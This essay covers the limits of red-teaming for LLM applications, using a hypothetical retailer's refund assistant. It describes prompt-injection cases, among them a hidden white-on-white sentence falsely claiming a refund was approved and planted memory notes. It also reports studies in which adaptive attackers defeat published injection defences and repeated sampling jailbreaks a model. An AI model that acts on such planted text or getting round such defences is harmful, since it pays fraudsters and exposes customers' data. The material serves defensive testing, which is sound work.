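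The second row is the fraud the retailer has most reason to fear. A customer writes politely about a kettle that arrived late. Further down the email, in white type on a white background, the customer has added a statement that the warehouse has inspected the return and approved a refund of 180 euros. A member of staff would not see this sentence, but the model reads it and calls the refund tool. The starter library provides almost no evidence about this attack, because it tests whether the model refuses forbidden requests, and paying refunds is the assistant's job. The tests must check whether the model treats a sentence in an email as proof of a return, and whether anything verifies the claim before the refund is paid.

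Like starter libraries, other red-teaming methods and datasets can leave such rows empty. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who design these methods and datasets, reports that only three participants had developed techniques for multi-turn conversations. Participants also tended to assess risk for a generic population, without separate attention to groups such as young or older people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risks an exercise covers can also change with the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

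### Flaws in the model and flaws around it

Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 generative AI products, describes an attack by five elements: the system, the actor, the actor's tactics and techniques, the weakness they exploit, and the impact. The actor may be an ordinary user who means no harm. The weakness may lie outside the model. One application that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, so an attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach the company's internal resources. Testers could not have found this weakness by sending the model harmful prompts, because the attack didn't depend on the model's output.

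In another case, the team connected a language model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice to build a system that could conduct a scam by telephone. Part of the weakness was that the model could be jailbroken. But testing its written replies would not have shown that the complete system could hold a conversation with a victim.

Whether the retailer issues the false refund also depends on the payment service. If the service pays any amount up to 200 euros on any valid order, the only protection is the model's judgement. If it also requires a warehouse scan of the returned kettle, the hidden sentence cannot trigger the refund, even if it misleads the model. OWASP therefore advises testers to bypass the model and send crafted requests straight to the system that controls access to the tools, where rules that exist only in the system prompt have no effect. The retailer's team could request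 250 euros, a refund on a stranger's order, and a second refund on an order it has already refunded.

This separation makes a result easier to use. If the payment service rejects all three requests, that finding holds however the model behaves, and the team doesn't have to repeat the test for every phrasing and language. The hidden-instruction test is still necessary because this one doesn't cover a payment that satisfies the service's rules but is made for the wrong reason.

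Majumdar and colleagues think that most AI red teaming starts too late and is too narrow. They distinguish red teaming a model from red teaming the whole system, which they spread over seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the retailer's red team might ask whether an AI assistant should pay refunds at all, or only prepare them for a person to approve. The answer could remove several rows from the table before anyone writes a prompt. At the data stage, the team would ask who can edit the product descriptions, and at retirement, whether the old assistant's payment credentials still work.

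Majumdar and colleagues propose the lifecycle but report no trial comparing it with narrower testing. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. The early stages still help the retailer, because removing a permission takes less work than testing every way someone could abuse it.

### OWASP's procedure

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) covers models, applications, multimodal interfaces (those that accept images or sound as well as text) and AI agents. It divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase as it appeared in the draft OWASP released for public comment in July.

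In the first three phases, testers decide most of what the tests will cover. They agree on objectives and rules, gather information about the target, and then map every point where someone could reach or influence it. The map includes the trust boundaries, where text from outsiders meets data or tools that outsiders should not control. Testers then compare the map with lists of known threats to produce a test plan. Testers who send the starter library straight to the assistant start at phase four.

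The fifth phase covers whether an attack can outlast one conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. The retailer's table omits this. If the assistant saves notes on each customer, a fraudster could plant a sentence in them in March and claim the refund in April. The table would then need to list saved memory as another entry route, and the tests would have to run across separate sessions.

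The manual's scope is wider than that of Majumdar's model-level testing, but its phases describe how to test a system that already exists. Its planning phase is for setting the objectives of the test, whereas Majumdar's inception stage is for questioning the product itself. OWASP (2025) had already announced a guide that ranged from model-level vulnerabilities to system integration problems, so the manual's attention to whole systems is not new. A team can also complete all eight phases with a poor map, because testers must look for entry points, but whether they recognise the harms that could follow depends on what they know about the system's users.

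### Harms that nobody put on the list

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population for whom testers wrote a threat model and the population that uses the system. He accepts that automated red teaming now finds more flaws than people do on standard benchmarks, faster and at lower cost. But he objects that a benchmark fixes the list of harms in advance. An automated attacker can search that list more thoroughly, but he thinks it rarely reveals that a harm is missing from the list.

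He supports the argument with precedents from cryptography and medicine. Academic cryptographers long judged a system by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and criminals exploiting human procedures. Later researchers found attacks that the mathematical proofs did not cover, such as recovering a secret key from the time a calculation takes. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

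Both precedents support the claim that a sound test can be uninformative about whatever it leaves out. They give weaker support to Gaikwad's further claim that the remedy always came from outsiders. According to his own references, the papers on timing attacks and induced hardware faults appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, two of cryptography's main conferences. The drug regulator reversed its own rule. The oximeter case suggests a different difficulty, because researchers had documented the effect by 2005 and nobody with the power to correct it did so.

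Gaps in red teaming are also more dangerous than gaps in a drug trial because attackers, unlike patients, can deliberately exploit them. A fraudster who learns that the assistant is careless in Turkish can have his email translated, so any attacker can use a weakness in a language that few customers use.

Gaikwad tested part of his argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. He machine-translated harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and had another model label the replies. He excluded the requests about copyright because the model failed to write song lyrics in Yoruba out of poor Yoruba, not caution. None of the remaining 75 requests drew an unsafe reply in English, but between five and eight did in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 in 375 attempts.

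According to Gaikwad, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 800 if the true rates were equal. That calculation treats the 375 attempts as independent, but they are 75 requests in five translations, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than one in 800. He acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies, and that the experiment cannot distinguish translation errors from the judge's mistakes.

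A larger problem is that the experiment doesn't match the argument. Every harm it tested was already on HarmBench's list, and only the language was new. An automated procedure found the failures in about two hours on one computer. This is a good reason to include languages in a coverage table, but it doesn't show that automation fails to discover missing kinds of harm. Gaikwad says he would be refuted on that point if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found harms specific to other regions as often as evaluators from those regions do, but his paper doesn't make that comparison.

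He also considers whether developers could close the gap by repairing failures after release. He thinks this helps, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so some victims never appear in them. The retailer has a similar problem if only its English-speaking staff read complaints. It can invite Turkish-speaking staff and customers to suggest what might go wrong before the team finalizes its list, then use software to generate many variants of their suggestions.

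### When the harm depends on the reader

Some gaps remain even if the team asks the right question in the right language. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in both fields had written profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a person described in one of the profiles.

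A judge without the user's profile scored the answers about 5, or "safe". When the judge had the profile of a highly vulnerable person, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people with low vulnerability, the score given without a profile was if anything too cautious. The researchers then added up to five personal details to the question, as a real user might, and collected new answers. The score for highly vulnerable people rose to almost 4, but was still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile.

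Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge's marks with those of human experts. A model that has just read a list of hardships may mark an answer down because of the list, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some drop is still plausible, because whether a reply is safe can depend on the customer's circumstances. If the retailer's assistant tells a customer with a faulty heater to switch it off and wait ten days for a replacement, that is reasonable advice for most people but could be dangerous for a frail person living alone in January. A judge given only the reply cannot tell these cases apart, so the team must include the customer's circumstances in both the test and the marking instructions.

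### Why a count of vulnerability types is not coverage

Red-teaming reports often measure coverage by counting categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a "Coverage Score", the number of threat categories, out of six, that an attack run activated. A run with just one success in each category would get the maximum score, though the paper also reports five other measures.

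Flaws occur in combinations, so counting the types of attack tested can overstate coverage. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a tool that attacks software agents, and classifies its attacks by nine categories of risk and twelve strategies. Within its first 500 successful attacks, the tool had reached every risk and every strategy. But of the 108 possible pairs of risk and strategy, it had reached just over 95 in one class of attack and just over 65 in the other. In the second class, roughly two pairs in five had no successful attack, although some of those pairs may make little sense.

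The retailer's table has six dimensions instead of two. It covers four harms, three entry routes, four levels of access, two kinds of exchange, three languages in two media and four groups who might suffer, which makes 2,304 possible cells. Many of these are impossible or pointless. Still, the team could truthfully report that it tested "all four harms, all three routes and all three languages" after only four tests.

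A published list of risks also covers only what its publisher chose to include. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models deals with the model as a component inside an application, and refers readers to a separate list once the model has tools, memory and the power to act. A supplier could therefore test all ten entries and never try the refund tool. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that the warning signs in OWASP's criteria for choosing a red-teaming supplier include vague claims of complete coverage and tests that examine a model's output but not its tool calls.

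Arranging tests in a grid is more informative than reporting a total, because empty cells show what hasn't been tested. *CART* (2026) does this with risks as rows and the model's abilities as columns. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) measures variety within its categories: how similar the scenarios are in meaning, whether types of attack are balanced, and how many turns and tools each scenario involves. These measures help prevent a test set from being 500 versions of one idea, but they can't show that a whole risk is missing, because a very diverse set of scenarios may still include none about refunds.

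Coverage of attacks and the attack success rate can also change independently. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that three defences removed 7.3% to 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities it had found, but none reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

### Ordinary requests

An assistant that refused every email would pass all 500 prompts, just like the stub that always refuses, but it would be useless to customers. The test suite therefore needs ordinary requests with a correct outcome for each, such as the refund arriving, the address changing, or the customer getting an accurate answer.

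The most useful ordinary requests to test are those that resemble attacks. A customer may write angrily, order a kitchen knife, or ask the assistant to "ignore my last email". Honest customers also include instructions in their messages, such as asking for a refund to a new card because they lost the old one. The team can write a harmless version of every attack, changing only the fact that makes the request fraudulent. If the assistant rejects both versions, it has learned to avoid the subject rather than to recognise the fraud.

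Safety measures can cause such errors. Reflection AI found that training its safety teacher reduced compliance with harmless requests. These errors are easy to overlook because they affect a small share of requests. If the retailer receives 1,000 justified refund requests a week and a new filter blocks 3% of them, 30 customers a week don't get their money. The team should test ordinary requests in every language the system supports, since a filter that works well in English may block more honest customers in Turkish.

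Ordinary requests also help testers interpret attack results. OWASP recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. If a justified refund fails in staging because the payment connection is broken, every fraudulent refund will fail too, and those failures won't show whether the controls work.

### The objection that full coverage is impossible

No team will test all 2,304 cells in the table, and a longer table would still omit something. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that red teaming can cover only the threat models and attacker behaviour that someone imagined at design time, so operators also need continuous monitoring after release.

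That is a good argument against claiming that a system is safe in general, but a much weaker one against a narrower claim. The retailer can say that its team found no way to obtain a false refund through English or German emails without attachments, and then list what it did not test. OWASP explicitly advises teams to set minimum coverage before they begin and to report untested categories as findings.

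Attackers won't stay within the limits of the claim, so the retailer should build those limits into the product where possible. If nobody has tested photos, the application can remove attachments before they reach the model. If nobody has tested Turkish, staff can answer Turkish emails until someone has. Limits enforced by the software make untested cells hard for attackers to reach, but the team must then test those limits too.

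The team can prioritize the remaining cells by severity. For agents, OWASP suggests weighing how much the system can do without approval, whether the damage persists or spreads, and whether anyone can reverse it. On that basis, false refunds and disclosed data come first, because fraudsters can repeat a successful trick and nobody can take back an email once a stranger has read it. Insults come much lower, even though they make up a large part of the starter library. OWASP also cautions against dismissing a severe outcome just because tests rarely produce it.

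A sensible plan would test the severe cells in depth and sample the others. For the sample, the team could choose cells so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, such as each harm with each combination of language and medium. This takes at least 24 cells instead of 2,304, but the sample can miss a flaw that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as a Turkish instruction in a photo that works only after a refusal. When the team can describe such a combination and the loss would be serious, it should write that test by hand.

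## What a starter attack library can show

Filling the empty rows of the table would improve the retailer's list of tests, but even a complete list can contain only weak attacks. The third premise is that the attacks were as strong as those the retailer should expect. For the 500 prompts, that depends on who has already seen them and how much further a real fraudster would go.

### How a library is built

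As in the retailer's library, transformations such as an encoding or a role-play script turn each base request into several attacks. The names for these parts vary by tool.

In garak, an open-source scanner for language models, "probes" send the prompts and "detectors" judge the replies. The scanner collects several replies to each prompt because a model may answer differently each time. Probes often generate tens of thousands of replies, according to garak's *Understanding detectors*, so people can't read them all. Some detectors search for keywords, and others use a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. A keyword detector written to catch slurs would pass a polite reply confirming a fraudulent refund.

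Promptfoo, another red-teaming tool, calls its generators of base requests "plugins" and its transformations "strategies". Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* groups the strategies by how they deliver an attack. Static strategies apply a fixed rule, such as an encoding, and take few resources to run. Dynamic strategies use a second model to rewrite a request after each refusal, until an attack works or the models have processed as much text as the token budget allows. Multi-turn strategies spread the attack over a conversation that may begin harmlessly and escalate. Another group hides instructions in web pages that an agent will read.

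Promptfoo estimates that most encodings raise the attack success rate by 20 to 30%, iterative rewriting by 60 to 80%, and most multi-turn strategies by 70 to 90%. These vendor figures are more useful for ranking strategies than for predicting success rates. More expensive attacks aren't always stronger. Promptfoo gives its highest cost rating to a method that calculates which characters to add to a prompt, but estimates an increase of only 0 to 10%.

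### What the tools supply

The table compares what three tools supply with what a team has to add. It draws on garak's *Getting Started*, Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* and Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*.

| Tool | Ready-made | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|
| garak | All active probes, each with its recommended detectors | The target, a plugin for any new prompts, and ideally a description of the agent's tools |
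| PyRIT | Scenarios that bundle attacks, data and scoring, for harms such as leaks, scams and cyber abuse | The target, a configuration that registers judges and datasets, and tests of the application's own rules |
| Promptfoo | Five tests per plugin, in English, sent unchanged and through two jailbreak strategies | A full description of the application, its rules, other languages and multi-turn attacks |

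Promptfoo's default setup goes beyond the retailer's static library because it includes a strategy that learns from earlier attempts. Some of its plugins also test for unauthorised data access or commitments that nobody approved. But the team has to tell the tool that this retailer requires a warehouse scan before a refund. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls the description of the application "the single most important part of your configuration". In its example, the team for an online shop enters a demand for a full refund outside the shop's policy, together with the policy itself, and the software develops attacks from both.

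The garak scanner has a probe for agents with tools, called Agent Breaker, but a default scan leaves it out. The team supplies a list of tools, and a second model looks for weaknesses in each one and tries up to five times to exploit them. Each attempt starts a new conversation and builds on the earlier failures. If the team supplies no list, garak prompts the agent to list its tools. If the agent omitted its refund tool, the most important test would not run. The probe also verifies success by conversing with the agent, so the retailer should check the payment records as well.

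Using several tools increases the number of prompts more than it increases their variety. PyRIT includes a family of encoding attacks named after garak, and Promptfoo has plugins for public collections such as HarmBench, BeaverTails and DoNotAnswer. A team that runs PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo may send closely related attacks three times.

The team also can't easily decide which tool tested its assistant hardest. Garak's developers say in its *FAQ* that its results don't have scientific validity and that scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared. DefectDojo, a program for managing security findings, leaves some PyRIT scores out of its severity ratings because their scales differ between runs. The libraries also change, so a score should come with the version of the tool that produced it. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates PyRIT 1.0.0 to July 2026 and 1.1.0 to September.

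To help users judge whether a score is good, garak compares the target with a selection of recent models. Suppose the retailer's assistant resists 62% of a probe's attacks, while the comparison models resist 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The assistant's relative score is (62 − 50)/10 = +1.2, which garak's *Calibration* labels "much better than average", although 38% of the attacks succeeded. The comparison may help a team choose between models, but outperforming other models does not reduce the harm to a customer whose data leaks.

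### Why libraries lose force

An attack library is usually most effective when it is first published. Many of its prompts were included because they had worked against some model. Developers can then download the prompts and either add them to their training data or write a filter that recognises them. Promptfoo warns that static attacks are easy to detect and that developers have often patched the underlying models against them.

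A developer can fix the recorded examples without fixing the weakness. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trace this to how defences decide what to block. Many filters learn from a limited set of injections, most of them phrased as commands. An attacker can pursue the same aim with a statement about something people have already agreed, and the filter may let it through. The sentence hidden in the kettle complaint falsely states that the warehouse has approved a refund, but contains no order to pay it.

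Their study used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools while reading text that an attacker may have altered. The benchmark's fixed attacks rarely succeeded against the best defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded against these up to 50% of the time. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the success rate of the strongest attack on each defence, averaged over all the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when attackers could revise their injections. The increase is hard to interpret because He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 cases that they had selected as vulnerable, and that selection may account for some of the increase.

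Repetition weakens a library further, since similar prompts may all fail for the same reason. Generating more prompts by machine doesn't necessarily help. He and colleagues point out that an attacking model rewarded only for success can end up repeating one trick in new words, so they also rewarded theirs for using strategies absent from its earlier successes.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

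The usual way to show that a defence works is to run known attacks against it and report how few succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether such claims hold when the attacker knows about the defence and works to defeat it. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, selected 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

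All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores the results, selects the most promising and uses them to improve the next attempt. The study carried out this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a prompt would help. The researchers found these unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, which receives a higher reward when its prompts come closer to success.
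- Search methods keep a population of prompts, and a language model rewrites the better ones.
- People invent and refine attacks themselves. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring software.

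Two of the defences show how misleading the static attacks had been. Spotlighting marks which parts of a prompt come from a trusted source, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search method succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request didn't prevent this, because the agent treated the attacker's task as part of that request.

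The study is strong evidence against the claim that a low static score shows a defence is robust. It is much weaker evidence of how often such defences would fail in a shop. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and they did not measure how difficult that was. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so the results do not support ranking the 12. An operator who only needs an attack to cost more than it earns could accept a defence that fails the study's standard, but would have to find out what the attack costs.

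### Adaptive attacks on a small budget

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more limited attacker. It can plant text where an agent will read it and see whether the planted instruction worked, but it doesn't know the model's weights or which defence is running. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the injections. It starts with existing attacks, ranked by how many user requests each one hijacked. In each round, it analyses why some worked better than others, writes a new injection and receives its score. The attacker gets six rounds for each target and keeps the best injection it wrote.

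Ma and colleagues first ran AgentDojo's fixed attack without any defence, and it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5. Every real defence therefore scored near zero on this model, as a defence that did nothing would have. The retailer can check for the same problem by running its 500 prompts with the outer filter switched off. If all 500 still fail, the clean result provides no evidence that the filter works.

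The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences that had appeared strong against the fixed attack. PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter screen the text before the agent reads it, while DRIFT restricts what the agent may do.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
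| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| DRIFT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

These rates are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached with more resources, and they depend heavily on the model. But an attacker who can rent access to a good language model could afford six rounds. A fraudster writing to the retailer would also get more information than AutoDojo's attacker, which learns only whether an injection worked. The assistant might tell him exactly which refund condition he failed to meet.

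Three other defences still gave some protection because they limit the agent's actions or track where information came from, so rewording an injection helps the attacker less. Progent, which restricts tool calls according to the user's request, held AutoDojo's success rate to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini and reduced the completion of ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced task completion by between a quarter and a half because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed.

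Ma and colleagues also compared requests that fully specify an action, such as a change of address, with requests that leave the action to outside text, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the open ones. The retailer's assistant has a very open task because it reads whatever arrives and decides what to do. A filter's average score on mixed tasks may therefore overstate how well it would protect the assistant.

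Adaptive attacks also vary widely in strength. With the same number of trials against DataFilter on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 33.4% of cases, while the best of four earlier adaptive methods succeeded in 5.7%. A supplier could therefore truthfully report an adaptive test that used a weak attacker. Ma and colleagues cite a warning from image recognition research, where a 2020 study broke thirteen defences that their developers had already tested against adaptive attacks.

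### When the better defence depends on the attack

Static tests can make defences look better than they are, and results in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) suggest that they can also rank defences in the wrong order. A retailer relying on them to choose between two products could therefore pick the weaker one.

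They compared two ways of training a model to ignore planted instructions. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) teaches the model to write the answer it would have given without the instruction. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains the model so that its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, resemble those for the same prompt without the instruction. It does this at the last few positions before the model starts to reason.

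On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and these attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. A buyer who had seen only the fixed-attack results would have chosen BCT, which did worse against the trained attackers.

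The two pairs of figures come from different benchmarks, so some of the change may come from the tasks. The static pair measures injections into classification tasks, and the adaptive pair measures whether a planted instruction could make the model begin its answer with "Hacked". Shah and colleagues describe BCT as ahead on this model's static evaluations generally, so the difference in benchmarks alone probably doesn't explain the switch in rank, though it might explain the size of the switch.

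On another model, Phi-4-reasoning, BCT resisted the adaptive attacks better than ACT but did worse at ordinary tasks. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but neither held up against the trained attacker. The retailer therefore can't conclude that ACT is the better product for its own assistant. It would have to attack each defence running on the model it plans to use.

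### The objection that most attackers copy

A shop's security team might reply that its customers don't train attacking models and that most people who try to misuse a chatbot paste in something they found online, so a library of published prompts is a realistic test. Figures on how often real attackers do this are hard to find, but the claim is plausible because copying an attack takes seconds and is easier than inventing one. He and colleagues also cite an analysis of jailbreaks in which later attacks often reused and recombined earlier strategies.

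That analysis supports only part of the objection. Someone who reuses a strategy may still change the wording, and a filter that catches the old wording can miss the new version. Copycats also use attacks that are circulating now, which may be newer than the starter library's last update. A team that wants to represent copycats needs to update its collection regularly.

With that condition, the objection holds for attackers who have little to gain and give up quickly. A bored customer who wants a screenshot of the assistant swearing will probably try one or two prompts from a forum and leave. The same is true of someone who sends an identical injection to thousands of companies without looking at the replies. The retailer can reasonably give a current library a good deal of weight as evidence about these attackers.

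The objection fails when an attacker gains from each success, can see what happened and can try again, as a refund fraudster can. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 hostile emails, of which 990 contain published prompts that fail and ten come from one fraudster. His seventh email works, and he reuses its wording in the last three, so he receives 800 euros. The library covers 99% of the emails but none of the ones that caused the loss. If he posts his wording online, copycats will have a prompt that the library lacks.

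Stalkers and competitors may have even stronger reasons to persist. Somebody looking for a former partner's address needs to succeed only once, and may know enough about that person to write a convincing request. The risk from such attackers doesn't depend on what share of people merely copy prompts.

### Setting an attack budget

To test against attackers who adapt, the team has to decide how hard its testers should try and set this in advance as an attack budget. The budget should cover money, working time, the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge of the system and the feedback after each attempt. Without these details, "we found no successful attack" could mean that the testers tried for an afternoon or for a month.

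Attacks can require vastly different amounts of computation. Nasr and colleagues mention a gradient method that takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a short string of characters. AutoDojo needed six rounds per target. Promptfoo's dynamic strategies stop when they reach their token budget, so a clean result may only mean that they used up their tokens before finding a successful attack.

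*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under 300 dollars each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks the testers tried. A price is more useful to an operator than a success rate, because the operator can compare it with what the attacker stands to gain. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the testers' spending gives at most a lower bound on the price of a successful attack, and only for the methods they used.

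The retailer can estimate how much a fraudster could gain from refund fraud. Suppose the payment system suspends refunds once the assistant has paid out 3,000 euros without matching returns. A new trick can then earn a fraudster at most 3,000 euros before someone investigates, and a fraudster who acts for profit shouldn't spend more than that to find one. The retailer could give its testers the same budget, for instance 40 hours of skilled work at 60 euros an hour and 600 euros for an attacking model. Lowering the limit to 600 euros would reduce the fraudster's maximum gain, and therefore the necessary test budget, by four fifths.

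This estimate can be too low because several fraudsters may search at once and share what they find, and some people attack a company for amusement or revenge. The retailer can compensate by giving its testers advantages an outsider would lack, such as the system prompt, the filter's result for every message, and permission to keep writing after a customer would have been blocked. Security researchers commonly assume that an attacker knows how a system works, because secrets leak and employees leave.

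The team should also record when each new kind of successful attack appeared. If testers found three kinds in the first ten hours and none in the next thirty, more hours of the same work may add little. If they found a new kind in the final hour, the testing was too short to show when new kinds would stop appearing. The team should then fix the problems found so far and continue testing.

Disclosure of customer data doesn't fit this calculation, because the harm to the customer can be far greater than anything the attacker earns. No testing the retailer can afford will reproduce the persistence of a stalker with unlimited patience. It would be safer to prevent the assistant from retrieving addresses that don't belong to the verified sender, and then test that restriction by attacking it directly. The results for Progent suggest that such limits are harder to bypass through prompts than a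 filter, if they are specified correctly.

### Using the library for what it can do

The starter library is still worth running, and it should come first because it takes little effort. Its simplest use is to check that the testing software runs. In garak's *Basic test*, a stub model scores 10 out of 10 because the detector passes every output, so the score shows only that the software ran.

For a positive control, the retailer can send the full library to a model it knows is vulnerable, which tests the prompts as well as the judge. That model must be able to understand the attacks, because a model that can't read Morse code, for example, will pass a Morse code test without refusing anything.

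Running the library against the real assistant can reveal gross failures, such as a missing filter, the wrong system prompt or a replacement model that was never trained to refuse. A single harmful reply to a well-known prompt deserves an immediate response, because an attacker can repeat it without skill or money. A clean result makes these failures less likely, but it is little evidence that the assistant would withstand a fraudster who adapts.

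The successful prompts are the most valuable part of the run. Promptfoo has a strategy that automatically adds earlier failures to later tests, and *Red teaming*, the guide to Strands Agents' toolkit, advises developers to keep successful attacks as a regression suite. The retailer might begin with five prompts that succeeded against an early version of the assistant, then add the frauds its own testers discover. The harmless version of each attack belongs in the suite too.

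Prompts that failed can also serve as starting points for an adaptive attacker, as existing injections did in AutoDojo. The team should still keep the originals, because a real fraudster can reuse an old prompt that works. Ma and colleagues required every new injection in AutoDojo to differ from the ones it started with, so AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, especially against weak defences.

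## How much a success rate or a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer has attacked a faithful copy of its assistant, covered the right frauds, and hired testers as persistent as a fraudster. How much a result such as 3% or 0 out of 500 proves still depends on whether the judge caught the successful attacks and whether the run contained enough independent trials. The retailer wants to claim that fewer than one in a thousand hostile emails will lead to a false refund or a data leak.

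### What a success rate measures

A success rate describes the attacks the team happened to send, but the retailer needs to know about attacks it hasn't seen. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the rate to the results of a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years and 40% of those on the old drug do, doctors use the figures to estimate survival among future patients. An attack success rate similarly estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, will meet a certain definition of success.

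Comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable. Similarly, comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate wouldn't show which drug is better. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its own probability, which it isn't if the prompts don't represent the attacks in question or the judge mislabels the replies.

Published comparisons sometimes fail the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, while an established method called GCG succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang's method was allowed 392 replies per request and GCG was allowed one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time. The gap may therefore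 reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the attack.

Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. If the retailer's assistant fails on 6% of the insult prompts and 2% of the fraud prompts, the difference may be because the fraud prompts were less well written. The two rates would be comparable if each set of prompts were a fair sample of what people send.

### Repeated attempts

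If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *K* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.5% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A supplier could truthfully report either 0.5% or 39% for the same assistant, but the second figure is closer to the chance that a fraudster with 100 email addresses would succeed at least once.

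Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much repetition can raise the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had sent the model 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, once each and reported a success rate of 31%. The best jailbreak in that study reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, a high setting that makes the model's word choices more random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. Repetition did about as well as the best jailbreak, so they recommend that anyone proposing a new attack first show that it beats repetition.

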